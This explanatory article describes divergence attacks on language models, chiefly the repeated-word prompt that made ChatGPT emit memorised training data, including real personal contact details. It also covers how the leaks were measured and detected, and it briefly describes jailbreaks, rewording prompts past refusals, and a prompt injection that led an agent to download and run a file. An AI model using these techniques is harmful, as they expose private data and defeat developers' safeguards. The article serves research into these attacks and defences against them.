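# Divergence attacks on language models

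## What a divergence attack is

A divergence attack is a prompt that makes a language model stop doing what the user asked and write something unrelated. In the standard example, from 2023, researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. It wrote "poem" several hundred times, then produced unrelated text, much of it nonsense. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small part of this text matched existing web text word for word and in one case included a person's email signature and contact details.

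Two years later Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, gave the term a precise meaning. On their definition an output is divergent if the model first performs a repetitive task correctly, then departs from the task, and carries on writing. A model that refuses at once has not diverged, and neither has one that writes "poem" three hundred times and stops. In a wider sense, divergence is the point at which a model stops doing any requested task, repetitive or otherwise, and produces unrelated text. (In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) the similar phrase "extraction divergence attack" refers to something else: an office document that a person and a model read differently.)

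### How a chat model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. In sampling, it picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so outputs vary.

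The probability of a whole passage follows from these single steps. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write it as a product. For a prompt p and a continuation y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, which is high for ordinary prose, it will produce a particular 50-token passage in only about one of 200 attempts. At 0.99 per token, it will do so in about 60% of attempts. A model that reliably reproduces a long passage must therefore be close to certain of nearly every token, and general fluency seldom gives that much certainty.

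Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text, only to predict the next token. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training turns it into an aligned model. Instruction tuning teaches it to follow requests, and a later phase rewards answers that people rate highly and teaches it to refuse some requests. Nasr and colleagues say it is hardly surprising when a base model emits passages from its training data, since it was trained to do exactly that. After alignment training, reciting a web page no longer necessarily earns the highest score.

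To get memorised text from a base model, someone can type the start of a passage and let the model continue it. A chat model does not allow this, because the chat software wraps every message in a chat template, a set of hidden markers that show which text came from the developer, which came from the user and where the model's reply begins. If a user types the first half of a famous opening sentence from Dickens, a base model will most likely produce the other half. A chat model receives the same words marked as a finished user message, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn. In the model's training, a reply usually follows that marker, so the likely output is the name of the novel or a question about what the user would like to know. The user cannot remove the marker, and so cannot make the model continue the unfinished sentence as if it were its own text.

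In 2023, asking ChatGPT to continue a text did little to extract its training data. Nasr and colleagues gave it a few random tokens from the web and told it to write them out and continue. It copied the tokens, then greeted the user and offered help. They also gave it the start of an encyclopaedia-style passage about the BBC, cut off just before the number of staff. ChatGPT replied that the user had not provided complete information about the staff, although the researchers had evidence that it had memorised the passage.

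The template is a weaker obstacle than this suggests, though, and its effect varies between models. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial chat models the opening words of well-known books and asked for the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without any trick, and in single runs they reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers had altered the wording of the request many times. Harry Potter was a favourable case, and most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. So the template stops models from continuing text by default, but whether a model will do so on request depends on its training.

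Models also learn the meaning of the markers imperfectly from training. The software developer Simon Willison, in a 2026 note on research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, reports that models identify the source of text partly by its style. He quotes the researchers' finding that slightly rewriting planted text, so that it looked less like what a given marker normally encloses, cut the average success rate of attacks from 61% to 10%, though a person would hardly notice the change. Behaviour learned this way can fail on input unlike anything in training, such as a page of one repeated word.

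### Two definitions of memorisation

A divergence attack matters most when the unrelated text comes from the training data, so researchers need to define what it means for a model to have memorised something. They use two definitions. Let X be the training set and let Gen(p) be the text the model generates from a prompt p.

A string x from the training set X is extractably memorised if someone without access to X can construct a prompt p that makes the model output x, written Gen(p) = x.

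Testing for discoverable memorisation requires access to the training data. The tester takes a training string [p||x], in which x directly follows p, and prompts the model with p alone. If the model's output, Gen(p), is x, then x is discoverable.

Memorized text can be discoverable without being extractable, or the reverse. Suppose the training data include the minutes of a village allotment society. If a tester enters the heading and the first few lines, and the model completes the next paragraph word for word, that paragraph is discoverable. But an outsider has no reason to type that heading, so nobody will extract the paragraph unless some other prompt produces it. Now suppose the model prints an email signature after several hundred repetitions of "poem". The signature is extractable, because the prompt required no knowledge of the training data. But when a tester enters the lines that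 came before the signature on the original page, the model may write a different, equally plausible sign-off, in which case the signature is not discoverable.

Both cases occur in practice. Nasr and colleagues compared the results of the two tests on a set of training sequences for GPT-Neo 6B, an open base model.

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extractable | 3,211 | 11,019 |

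Prompts that did not draw on the training set produced several hundred billion tokens of output, which contained only about a third of the discoverable sequences. That output also contained 618 sequences that the model had failed to complete when given their true beginnings. The researchers suspect this happened because the discoverability test used greedy decoding, which gave the model one deterministic attempt per sequence. A model can fail that attempt and still produce the text under sampling. These proportions can't be assumed to hold for training data in general, because earlier studies found about 1% of whole training sets discoverable, compared with 30% of this sample.

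Another weakness of the discoverability test is that it fits badly with chatbots, which answer in conversation. It suits models that continue a prompt, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of a set of long strings when given their true beginnings, although it had already printed all of them during the repeated-word attack. A tester who used only this test would have concluded that the model had memorised very little.

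Read literally, the formal definition of extractability, Gen(p) = x, is met whenever a user pastes a sentence into the prompt and the model repeats it on request. Cooper and colleagues ran this deliberately silly test on an instruction-tuned model with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. The model repeated both kinds at equal rates, so success was not evidence of memorisation. Prompts optimised by computer to elicit a chosen sentence can also succeed without memorisation. With such prompts, they obtained a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from Llama 2 13B, and then a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after that model's training ended.

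They propose a stricter definition with two requirements. The model must assign the training text a higher probability than comparable text that it cannot have seen, and the training text must be nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of queries. The second requirement makes a large difference. In Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* passed the memorisation threshold, but only 12.3% would appear verbatim within 100,000 queries. The rest of the text that passed is in the model in some form, but no practical amount of sampling would produce it.

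In the repeated-word attack, the model can't be copying a web page from the prompt, because the prompt contains only "poem". The model could still produce a short or formulaic string because it is predictable, without having memorized it, so researchers count only long verbatim matches, normally of at least 50 tokens.

### What can follow a divergence prompt

The attack does not always cause divergence, even when the reply is useless. The model may repeat the word until it reaches the limit on output length, or it may refuse to continue. ChatGPT told some users of the 2023 prompt that going on would not be productive. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers tests of a similar attack on the company's own models. It attributes many of the cases without divergence to refusals, and others to models that seemed confused by the request.

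After a model diverges, its output may be meaningless fragments and strings of unconnected words, or it may be fluent but invented. The 2023 paper includes a long output in which ChatGPT, asked to repeat "book", began writing book reviews. The reviews have publication dates, star-rating headings and a chatty tone, and a reader could easily mistake them for pages copied from a blog. However, one plot summary has the heroine torn between a man named Fowler and "a soldier named Fowler", which suggests that the model made the text up.

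The same run also contains memorised text, which is what makes divergence a privacy problem. One long sentence listing an author's series and their titles matches the reference data word for word, and the researchers consider a match of that length very unlikely to be chance. The ten-token phrase "I mean, it was dark, but" also occurs in the data, but they consider that match likely to be chance because any reviewer might write it. A single reply can therefore contain both invented and memorised passages that are indistinguishable by style. The two can also merge, as when ChatGPT combined two well-known software licences into a single text.

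The divergence rate, the share of prompts after which a model diverges, is different from the leak rate, the share of output that is memorised. All twelve open models that Nasr and colleagues tested for the 2025 paper diverged, some of them often, but they almost never diverged into memorised text. A high divergence rate is evidence that a model stops doing its task when given strange input, but is not on its own evidence of a leak.

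### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and drift

Divergence attacks are easily confused with other ways of making a model misbehave. The most similar is the jailbreak, in which a user phrases a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that people kept confusing the two terms. His definitions, reproduced on the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, describe jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. A successful jailbreak makes the model give a harmful answer to the question it was asked. The request in a divergence attack is harmless, and the harm comes from text that nobody specified. The attacker cannot choose which web page or whose signature will appear.

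In prompt injection, a term Willison coined, a third party puts instructions into untrusted text that an application combines with its developer's trusted instructions. Willison describes a 2024 demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger against an Anthropic system that operates a computer. A web page contained instructions to download a file and launch it, and the model did so. A model that has diverged, by contrast, is not following anyone's instructions.

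Gradual drift is a different failure from divergence and needs no attacker. Over a long conversation, a model's replies may slowly stop reflecting an early instruction, tone or fact, even though each reply still responds to the message before it. Divergence happens within a single reply, and an observer can usually identify the word where the model left the task. Nasr and colleagues also give a looser description, in which the generated text and the context of the prompt "become divorced". A conversation that has drifted far enough would fit that description too, which makes the distinction less clear.

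Divergence attacks also overlap with jailbreaks and prompt injection. Ahmed and colleagues count the 2023 attack as a jailbreak. There is a case for this, because developers train chat models not to recite their training data, and the repeated word defeated that training. The 2025 paper instead contrasts its attacks with earlier jailbreaks, which produced harmful content and no training data. The disagreement is about whether a jailbreak is defined by the safeguard it defeats or by a forbidden request that the model grants. An attacker could also use prompt injection to cause divergence, by planting a long run of one word in a document that an application passes to its model.

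Security taxonomies can avoid part of this difficulty by sorting attacks by the damage they do. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy that the US standards agency NIST published in 2025 classifies attacks by whether the attacker targets a system's availability, integrity or privacy. Under that scheme, a leak of personal details is a privacy violation whichever technique produced it. Leaks can also happen without divergence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was following the user's request when it recited most of a Harry Potter novel.

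## The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

The repeated-word attack worked in 2023 on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI has since blocked the prompt. The experiment still matters because the researchers who ran it have tried divergence prompts on other models, and none leaked a comparable amount of training data.

### Discovery and disclosure

On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on attacks for a different paper when he noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved very oddly if a prompt told it to say "poem poem poem". He and his colleagues did not understand what they had found until 31 July, according to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), a blog post that accompanied their paper. That day they first compared ChatGPT's output with The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and found long sequences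 of words in both.

Nasr and colleagues mention several independent researchers who found the same behaviour in early August. Like the team at first, these researchers did not realise that the model was reproducing its training data. This is easy to miss because memorised passages look just like invented ones. OpenAI had said that 100 million people used ChatGPT every week, and as far as the team could tell, none of them had noticed how often it could emit training data.

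The team sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August. They then waited 90 days, as security researchers commonly do to give a company time to deal with a flaw, and published on 28 November. They also sent early drafts to the developers of the open models in the study.

### Why ChatGPT looked safe

To judge the attack, the researchers needed to know how often ChatGPT emitted memorised text without it. The standard method for base models was to prompt the model with five random tokens from Wikipedia, let it continue, and search the output for verbatim matches in a large collection of web text. Because ChatGPT uses a chat template, the researchers had to ask it to copy out the tokens and continue.

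They collected 50 million tokens of output in this way. Only 0.02% of those tokens, or about 10,000, were in verbatim matches, enough for at most 200 separate passages of the minimum length. Even OPT 1.3B, a small open model that had memorised little, had a higher rate, 0.031%. The rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold a conversation, was 0.85%, roughly 40 times ChatGPT's.

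This gap had two possible explanations. ChatGPT might have memorised much less than the instruct model, perhaps because it was much smaller, since larger models tend to memorise more. Nasr and colleagues call this very unlikely in their 2025 paper, given how well ChatGPT performed. Or it might have memorised just as much, but its alignment training and chat template might have kept it from reproducing the text. The baseline could not distinguish the two, because a model scores close to zero whether it has memorised nothing or seldom reproduces what it has memorised, so the researchers needed a prompt that would stop ChatGPT from behaving like a chatbot.

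### The attack and its yield

ChatGPT diverged almost every time researchers asked it to repeat one word forever, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024), a doctoral thesis by a co-author of the paper on the attack. The researchers removed the repetitions and searched nine terabytes of web text for verbatim matches to the output that followed. They did this many times, with many different words.

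The researchers spent 200 dollars on queries and obtained more than 10,000 unique memorised examples, totalling several megabytes of text. The results section of the 2025 paper gives a more exact count of 27,171 for the same 200 dollars, although its introduction still gives "more than 10,000". On either count, the average cost was two cents or less per example. Both counts are lower bounds because the web text used to identify memorised examples did not contain all of ChatGPT's training data.

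Memorised text made up about 3% of the tokens ChatGPT generated under the repeated-word attack, 150 times the rate in the baseline test. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* reports a rate of over 5% in the strongest configuration.

The 3% is the share of ChatGPT's output that came from its training data. Cooper writes at one point that ChatGPT extractably memorises nearly 3% of its training data, but that share is unknown because OpenAI has not disclosed how much text it used. The text that the team actually extracted must have been a far smaller share of the training data. If the training data came to 500 gigabytes, five megabytes of extracted text would be a thousandth of one per cent of it.

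The attack rate was also about three times that of the instruct model. However, the instruct model was prompted with random snippets from Wikipedia and ChatGPT with a repeated word, so the difference does not mean that ChatGPT had memorised three times as much. A fairer comparison is how quickly each model produced memorised text it had not produced before. On that measure, Nasr and colleagues found the two about equal and ahead of every other model in the study. This supports the second explanation of the baseline, that ChatGPT had memorised a great deal of text but its chatbot behaviour had kept it hidden.

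Most of the extracted strings were short, but several hundred ran to more than 1,000 characters. The longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000. ChatGPT rarely repeated a string, with 93% appearing only once, 4% twice, and 0.05% ten times or more. If the model had memorized only a few passages, the same ones would have recurred often.

The number of different source texts was somewhat smaller than the number of unique strings, because some of the strings are near-duplicates. Among the 100 longest, which the researchers published, four contain the same passage about Harry Carey, a star of silent films.

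### What the output contained

The most convincing evidence of memorization came from random identifiers. ChatGPT printed an exact bitcoin address and working web addresses that contained long random codes. A model can't guess such strings, so it must have stored them.

Boilerplate is usually weaker evidence of memorisation. The output included software copyright headers, sequences of dates, and an alphabetical list of the world's countries. These appear on many web pages, and a model might well write the list of countries without having memorised any particular page. Some boilerplate is stronger evidence because it is much more specific. One of the longest strings is the legal disclaimer from an investment research firm's reports, which contains hundreds of words about Australian, American and New Zealand securities law. It matches the web text exactly, and a model would be very unlikely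 to compose the same wording independently.

ChatGPT also reproduced literature, including all of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and paragraphs from novels. It output program code, much of it JavaScript that had probably stayed in the scraped web pages by mistake, and a complete script from a machine-learning exercise. It also reproduced snippets of several research papers, including the full abstract of an article in *Nature*, and bibliographic details of hundreds of others. Some of the output was sexually explicit.

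A 404 Media reporter independently checked part of this for *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* (2023) and found passages from the paper's appendix on the open web. The sources included CNN, the book-review site Goodreads, WordPress blogs, fan wikis, the programming forum Stack Overflow, a casino wholesaler and comments by internet users. The reporter could not reproduce the attack because ChatGPT by then refused the request.

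The output after divergence was unrelated to the task, but the repeated word still had some influence on it. The literary passages came from prompts with the word "book" or "poem", and explicit words were more likely to produce explicit text. This gave an attacker a little control over the kind of text that appeared.

### Personal data

The researchers searched 15,000 outputs for personal data, using patterns that match phone and fax numbers, email addresses and postal addresses. They also used a language model to look for details that fixed patterns miss, such as an email address with "AT" and "DOT" spelled out, a social media handle, or a name with a date of birth. They then looked up each apparent detail in the collection of web text to check whether it was real or ChatGPT had invented it.

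About one output in five seemed to contain personal data, and in 85.8% of those the data was real. Memorised personal data therefore appeared in 16.9% of all outputs. The 85.8% figure is the more worrying, because it means that someone who saw a phone number in ChatGPT's output could reasonably have assumed it was genuine. Mostly invented numbers would have been of little use to a stranger.

The 16.9% figure is based on a very broad definition that included web addresses as well as phone numbers and birthdays. It amounts to about 2,500 outputs, yet the same paper reports recovering the personal information of "dozens of individuals". Many of the details probably belonged to businesses or appeared more than once. For the 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues counted only phone numbers and email addresses, and found at least one in 9.5% of diverged outputs (1,455 of 15,309). They used automatic tools,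 which they warn are not perfectly reliable.

A lookup in public web text can confirm that a phone number was on the web, but it can't confirm the leak of anything that was never public. 404 Media opened its report by saying that ChatGPT was full of sensitive private information. That goes further than this evidence, because every detail the researchers confirmed was already in a public dataset.

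The leak could still do harm. Someone whose email signature ends up on a web page does not expect a chatbot to give their mobile number to a stranger who asked it for the word "poem". The larger risk is that developers will train models on medical, legal or financial records, where a similar failure would expose text that no outsider could have found. With this in mind, the researchers advised against training or deploying language models for privacy-sensitive purposes "without extreme safeguards".

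### Why some words leaked more than others

The attack worked only with words that form a single token. With words of more than one token, ChatGPT either kept repeating them correctly or declined to continue. Even among single-token words, the results varied widely, and ChatGPT emitted training data 164 times as often when the researchers used "company" as when they used "know".

A gap this large can arise because two differences multiply. The amount of memorised text that a word yields depends on how often it makes the model diverge and on how much of the diverged output is memorised:

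memorised text per prompt = divergence rate × memorised text per diverged output

Nasr and colleagues found that some repeated words made the model diverge less often than others, and some produced less training data even when it did diverge. These effects multiply, so if one word causes divergence ten times as often as another, and its diverged outputs contain ten times as much memorised text, it will yield 100 times as much memorised text overall.

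This explains the size of the gap but not the ranking. The researchers don't say why "company" does better than "know", and the words' meanings don't obviously explain it. In the ranking they published in 2025, "one" is near the top, "thing" is near the bottom, and single letters appear at both ends.

An average rate for the attack, such as the 150-fold increase, therefore depends heavily on which words the researchers included. Someone who tried only "know", "thing" and "to" would have seen almost no memorised text and might have concluded that ChatGPT was safe.

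### How much more ChatGPT might have leaked

The researchers stopped after spending $200 on queries, when ChatGPT was still producing new strings at a steady pace. To estimate how much more training data it had memorized, they borrowed methods that ecologists use to count animals.

The simplest of these can estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 50 fish, and 10 have marks. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the original 100 were probably about a fifth of all the fish, which would put the total at about 500. In general, if she marks N fish and later catches K, of which L have marks, the estimate is N × K / L.

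The method assumes that all the fish are equally easy to catch, but a model is far more likely to produce some memorised strings than others. The likely ones turn up in both samples, which makes L too large and the estimate too small.

The researchers therefore used a method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, which allows for items that differ in how often they appear. It relies on the items that have appeared exactly once. If almost everything in a sample has appeared only once, there must be much more still to find. If most items have already appeared several times, the sample is probably close to complete. In its simplest form, the Good-Turing estimate is

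probability that the next item is new ≈ N₁ / N

where N₁ is the number of items seen exactly once and N is the total number of observations, including repeats. ChatGPT's strings give a high value. For every 100 different strings, 93 appeared once and 4 appeared twice. If the other 3 appeared between three and five times each, that makes 110 to 116 observations, and the chance that the next memorised string would be new comes to between 80% and 85%.

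That estimate covers only the next string, so the researchers ran a simulation to look further ahead. They used the estimated probabilities to draw an imaginary next string, added it to the counts, recalculated the probabilities, and repeated these steps until they had simulated 10 million outputs. This gave a lower bound of 1.5 million unique 50-token sequences.

The researchers called their forecast of how many sequences ChatGPT had memorised "likely an exceptionally poor estimate". They had already tested the method on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model that they could run for as long as they liked, by comparing each forecast with what the model went on to produce. The forecasts were consistently too low until they had extracted about 500 million memorised sequences, and they had less than a thousandth of that from ChatGPT. A small sample contains the strings that a model produces readily but very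 few of those that it produces once in a billion tokens, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many rare ones there are.

Instead they suggested a looser comparison. ChatGPT was producing new memorised text faster than any public model in the study, and the pace had hardly begun to slow. If it went on to slow down in roughly the way that GPT-Neo 6B had, the total would be in the hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. (These sequences must overlap heavily. Fifty tokens take up about 250 characters, so 200 million separate passages of that length would fill some 50 gigabytes.)

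The gigabyte figure is a guess, and the same paper gives a good reason to treat it with caution. When the researchers compared two open models, Pythia 1.4B at first produced more new memorised text than GPT-Neo 6B. After many more queries, Pythia's yield fell off sooner, and GPT-Neo turned out to have memorised more. The researchers concluded that an early rate of extraction predicts the total poorly. The gigabyte figure assumes that ChatGPT's early rate would develop like that of a different model from a different developer, and nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

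In the paper's introduction, the researchers make the more modest claim that more queries could have produced over ten times as much data. This is easier to believe, since more than 80% of the memorised strings were still new when they stopped. At several megabytes for 200 dollars, a gigabyte would have cost tens of thousands of dollars even if the yield had stayed constant, and the yield would have fallen as repeats became more common.

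### Whether the attack was specific to ChatGPT

In 2023 the researchers wrote that their attack was specific to gpt-3.5-turbo and that, to the best of their knowledge, it did not extract training data from any other production model they had tested. Their paper reports that LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, also diverged after repeating a single token many times, but it did not emit any training data.

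Later tests found divergence in the twelve open models mentioned earlier and in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial chat model released after the original study. Gemini diverged in 44% of 3,750 outputs, but very little of what it then wrote was memorised. Nasr and colleagues report that the attack did not work on GPT-4, OpenAI's more capable model at the time.

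## How divergence is detected and leaks are confirmed

After running a divergence prompt, a researcher has to determine whether the model left its task and, if it did, whether the text that followed is training data. The two questions require different tests, and a mistake in either test changes the rates the researcher reports.

### Has the model left its task?

Divergence is easy to detect with a repeated-word prompt, because only one next word is ever correct. If the user asked for "poem" forever, a short program can delete every "poem" from the start of the output and check whether anything remains. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) applied a test of this kind to the base model Llama 2 70B, using 500 repeated-token prompts. They counted an output as diverged once the model stopped repeating the token, which happened in 78% of cases. They then divided the diverged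 outputs into those with memorised text and those with meaningless text.

This rule is looser than the 2025 definition by Nasr and colleagues, which also requires the model to keep writing. "Ceased to repeat" could cover a chat model that writes the word forty times and then apologises. The difference probably mattered little for Llama 2 70B, because nobody had trained that base model to refuse, but it matters for chat models. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Google's testers did not count refusals or confused replies as divergence, and compared only the diverged outputs with the training data.

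Counting refusals as divergence changes both the divergence rate and the leak rate. Suppose that 1,000 outputs include 400 genuine divergences, 300 refusals and 300 outputs that repeat the word to the end, and that four of the divergences contain memorised text. The divergence rate is 40%, and the leak rate is 1% of diverged outputs. A tester who counted refusals as divergence would report a divergence rate of 70% and a leak rate of about 0.6%.

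Confused replies are harder to classify than refusals. If a user asks the model to repeat the word "poem" forever and it writes a sonnet, the program that deletes repetitions will leave plenty of text, though a person would probably say the model had misunderstood the request.

No program can check the output of an open-ended task word by word against a correct answer. If an essay on the history of tea turns to British tax law, the model may have drifted off topic, or it may be leading up to the Boston Tea Party, so someone has to judge. A study of a related failure gives some idea of how reliable such judgements are. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, collected responses to ordinary questions in which a model fell into a loop and repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Another language model identified the loops and marked where each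 one began. Human reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops, but they kept the marked starting point in only 74% to 92% of those. A loop is much easier to see than a change of subject, so judges would probably agree even less about where an essay left its topic.

### Automatic alarms

A company running a chat service would want to detect divergence while the model is still writing. Most published detectors look for nearly the opposite, a model that starts repeating itself when it shouldn't.

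The simplest detectors use only the text. *EMO* (2026), which presents a method for improving models' answers, includes a rule for responses longer than 4,000 tokens. The rule stops the model if the rate of new tokens stays below a tenth of a baseline rate for three stretches of 200 tokens. It caught 97% of degenerate responses and stopped no normal ones in its own calibration set, but it might do worse on new responses. The detector in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) fires when the text ends with at least four consecutive copies of the same string of 8 to 120 characters. Because it checks characters instead of tokens, it can catch loops without a regular cycle of tokens, which occur when the same characters are split into tokens in different ways.

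Other detectors use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. *Breaking the Loop* (2025) describes a small neural network that classifies outputs by how similar these activations are from token to token. Across six open models, it had an average accuracy of 95.24% and a false-positive rate of 2.59%. The accuracy figure is misleading. For Llama 2 13B, the detector scored 95% despite missing half of the repetitive outputs, because only about a tenth of the outputs in that test were repetitive, judging by the published figures. The detector also needs access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for commercial chat models.

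De Negri and colleagues compared the alarms more fairly by setting each one to go off on at most 5% of healthy responses in a validation set, then testing it on new responses from three open models. The table gives the share of loops that each alarm flagged and, in brackets, the share of those that it flagged before they began.

| What the alarm measures | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
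|---|---|---|---|
| How often the latest phrase has occurred before | 99% (14%) | 81% (30%) | 91% (7%) |
| Share of recent tokens that repeat earlier ones | 100% (27%) | 100% (36%) | 100% (20%) |
| Unusually low token-level entropy | 100% (11%) | 84% (12%) | 97% (8%) |
| Internal activations | 100% (66%) | 100% (59%) | 99% (26%) |

Counting repeated tokens detected loops as well as reading activations did, but it was hardly better than chance at warning of them in advance. Random alarms would have come before the loop in 17% to 34% of cases. The activation alarm gave advance warning of most loops in two of the models, but its share of early warnings fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral when the questions came from sources outside its training data.

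*Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports much earlier warnings, on average about 1,500 tokens before the repetition starts. It covers models that reason at length before answering. Their arguments start to go in circles before the wording repeats. The paper leaves out loops of numbers because calculations often need to repeat numbers.

This work has little bearing yet on divergence attacks, in which the user asks for the repetition. De Negri and colleagues classed requested repetition as healthy, but they did not test whether their alarms could distinguish it from a loop. A rule that counts repeated tokens would be triggered during the several hundred repetitions of "poem", while ChatGPT was still following the instruction. That could help a company stop the output early, but it would not show that the model had diverged. To detect divergence, the software would have to look for a long run with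 almost no new tokens, followed by a sudden increase in them. Such a rule would be easy to write, but none of these studies reports an error rate for one. A monitor might also use internal signs, such as the rise in token-level entropy that Ko and colleagues found before leaks.

### Searching for the text

Researchers can confirm a leak by searching the model's training data for the output if that data is published, but OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's. Researchers had the same problem in 2021 with GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and looked up its output on Google by hand. They confirmed about 600 memorised sequences, or roughly 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data.

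Nasr and colleagues automated this search. They combined four public datasets that other developers had built for training language models: The Pile (400 GB), RefinedWeb (1,080 GB), RedPajama (2,240 GB) and Dolma (5,600 GB). Removing duplicate documents left about nine terabytes.

Reading nine terabytes from beginning to end for every passage of output would take far too long, so the researchers built an index called a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, and a suffix array lists all the positions in alphabetical order of their suffixes. The word "banana" has six:

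| Place in the list | Suffix | Starts at letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | ana | 4 |
| 3 | anana | 2 |
| 4 | banana | 1 |
| 5 | na | 5 |
| 6 | nana | 3 |

A program checks whether "nan" occurs in "banana" by starting near the middle of the list, at "anana". This comes before "nan" in the alphabet, so the program discards the first three entries. The middle of the remaining three is "na", which also comes before "nan", so the program discards it and the entry before it. The only entry left, "nana", begins with "nan", so the string occurs in "banana", starting at the third letter. A search for "nab" would check the same three entries and find no match.

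Each comparison roughly halves the remaining list, so about 43 comparisons are enough to search nine trillion positions. The researchers treated the whole collection as one long string, which gave an index of 45 terabytes, five bytes for every byte of text. No single machine could hold the index in memory, so they split it into 32 parts and loaded them one at a time. Building the index and running every search in the study took three weeks on one large machine.

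### The 50-token rule

To decide how long a match must be to rule out coincidence, the researchers examined overlaps involving news articles written after RedPajama was created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens. They doubled this figure to be safe and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens.

The news articles are good evidence about ordinary prose, but contracts, software licences and cookie notices repeat much longer stretches of standard wording. In an appendix, the researchers call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and a lower one would have produced more matches. The comparisons between models changed little with the threshold, so they are more reliable than the totals.

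Length alone isn't enough, because many web pages contain fifty spaces in a row and a model can produce them without having memorised any of those pages. The researchers therefore also required a match to have high entropy, meaning that its characters are varied and hard to predict. This removed repeated spaces and lists of numbers.

The 50-token rule did not apply to the check on personal data because a phone number is far shorter than 50 tokens. An invented phone number is more likely than an invented paragraph to match something in nine terabytes of text by chance, so some of the details counted as real may have been invented.

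### What the search misses

To find out how much memorised text the automatic search had missed, the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs. They divided the text into 50-token pieces, entered each piece into Google, and counted it as memorised if it appeared nearly word for word on a web page. They found 150 of the 494 outputs, while the automatic search had matched 70.

Missing data may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods also used different rules. The manual search accepted near-copies. The automatic count required at least 80% of an output's tokens to be in exact 50-token matches, so it would have left out an output with one memorised paragraph among several invented ones. The manual search could also have overcounted, since a page found through Google may be newer than ChatGPT's training data.

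The researchers also estimated the effect of missing data by shrinking the collection. A random 200-gigabyte sample contained slightly under 20% of the matches found in the full nine terabytes. From how the total grew with size, they estimated that doubling the collection would yield about 20% more matches. This seems inconsistent with the manual search, which found more than twice as many. But the estimate assumes that new data would be similar to the old, and Google also indexes pages unlike anything in the four datasets.

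The number of matches depended on the kind of text in a dataset as well as its size. RefinedWeb is more than twice as large as The Pile but produced fewer matches. RedPajama produced the second-most matches, but almost all of them also appeared in one of the other datasets.

This could distort comparisons between models. The search found over ten times as much memorised text in the output of Mistral 7B as in that of Falcon 7B, an open model of similar size and accuracy. If the collection resembled Mistral's training data more closely, the search would exaggerate the difference. Nasr and colleagues think a tenfold gap is too large for this alone to explain. They are probably right, because Falcon's training data included RefinedWeb, which is also in the collection, so if anything the search should have made Falcon look worse.

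### Matches that may not be copies

A long match shows that the model reproduced existing text, but it does not prove that this exact text was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) examines cases in which a model completes a passage word for word although, by a common definition, the passage was not in its training data. Under that definition, a passage counts as part of the training data if the two share an n-gram, a run of tokens of a chosen length n. Fewer passages count as n grows, and if n is the length of the whole passage, it counts only if the training data contains an exact copy.

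This could happen if a model learned a passage from several slightly different copies, none of which shared a long enough run of text with it. The passage would still have come from the training data in an ordinary sense. This hardly matters for a leak of someone's address, since the address is exposed either way. But in a dispute over whether a developer trained on a particular document, a verbatim match would be weaker evidence than it looks.

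### Testing without a reference collection

An attacker who doesn't have nine terabytes of web text needs another way to pick out the memorised passages. Nasr and colleagues tried a membership inference test, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The test uses perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises the model. For a text y of n tokens,

perplexity(y) = exp(−(1/n) × [ln q(y₁) + ln q(y₂) + … + ln q(yₙ)])

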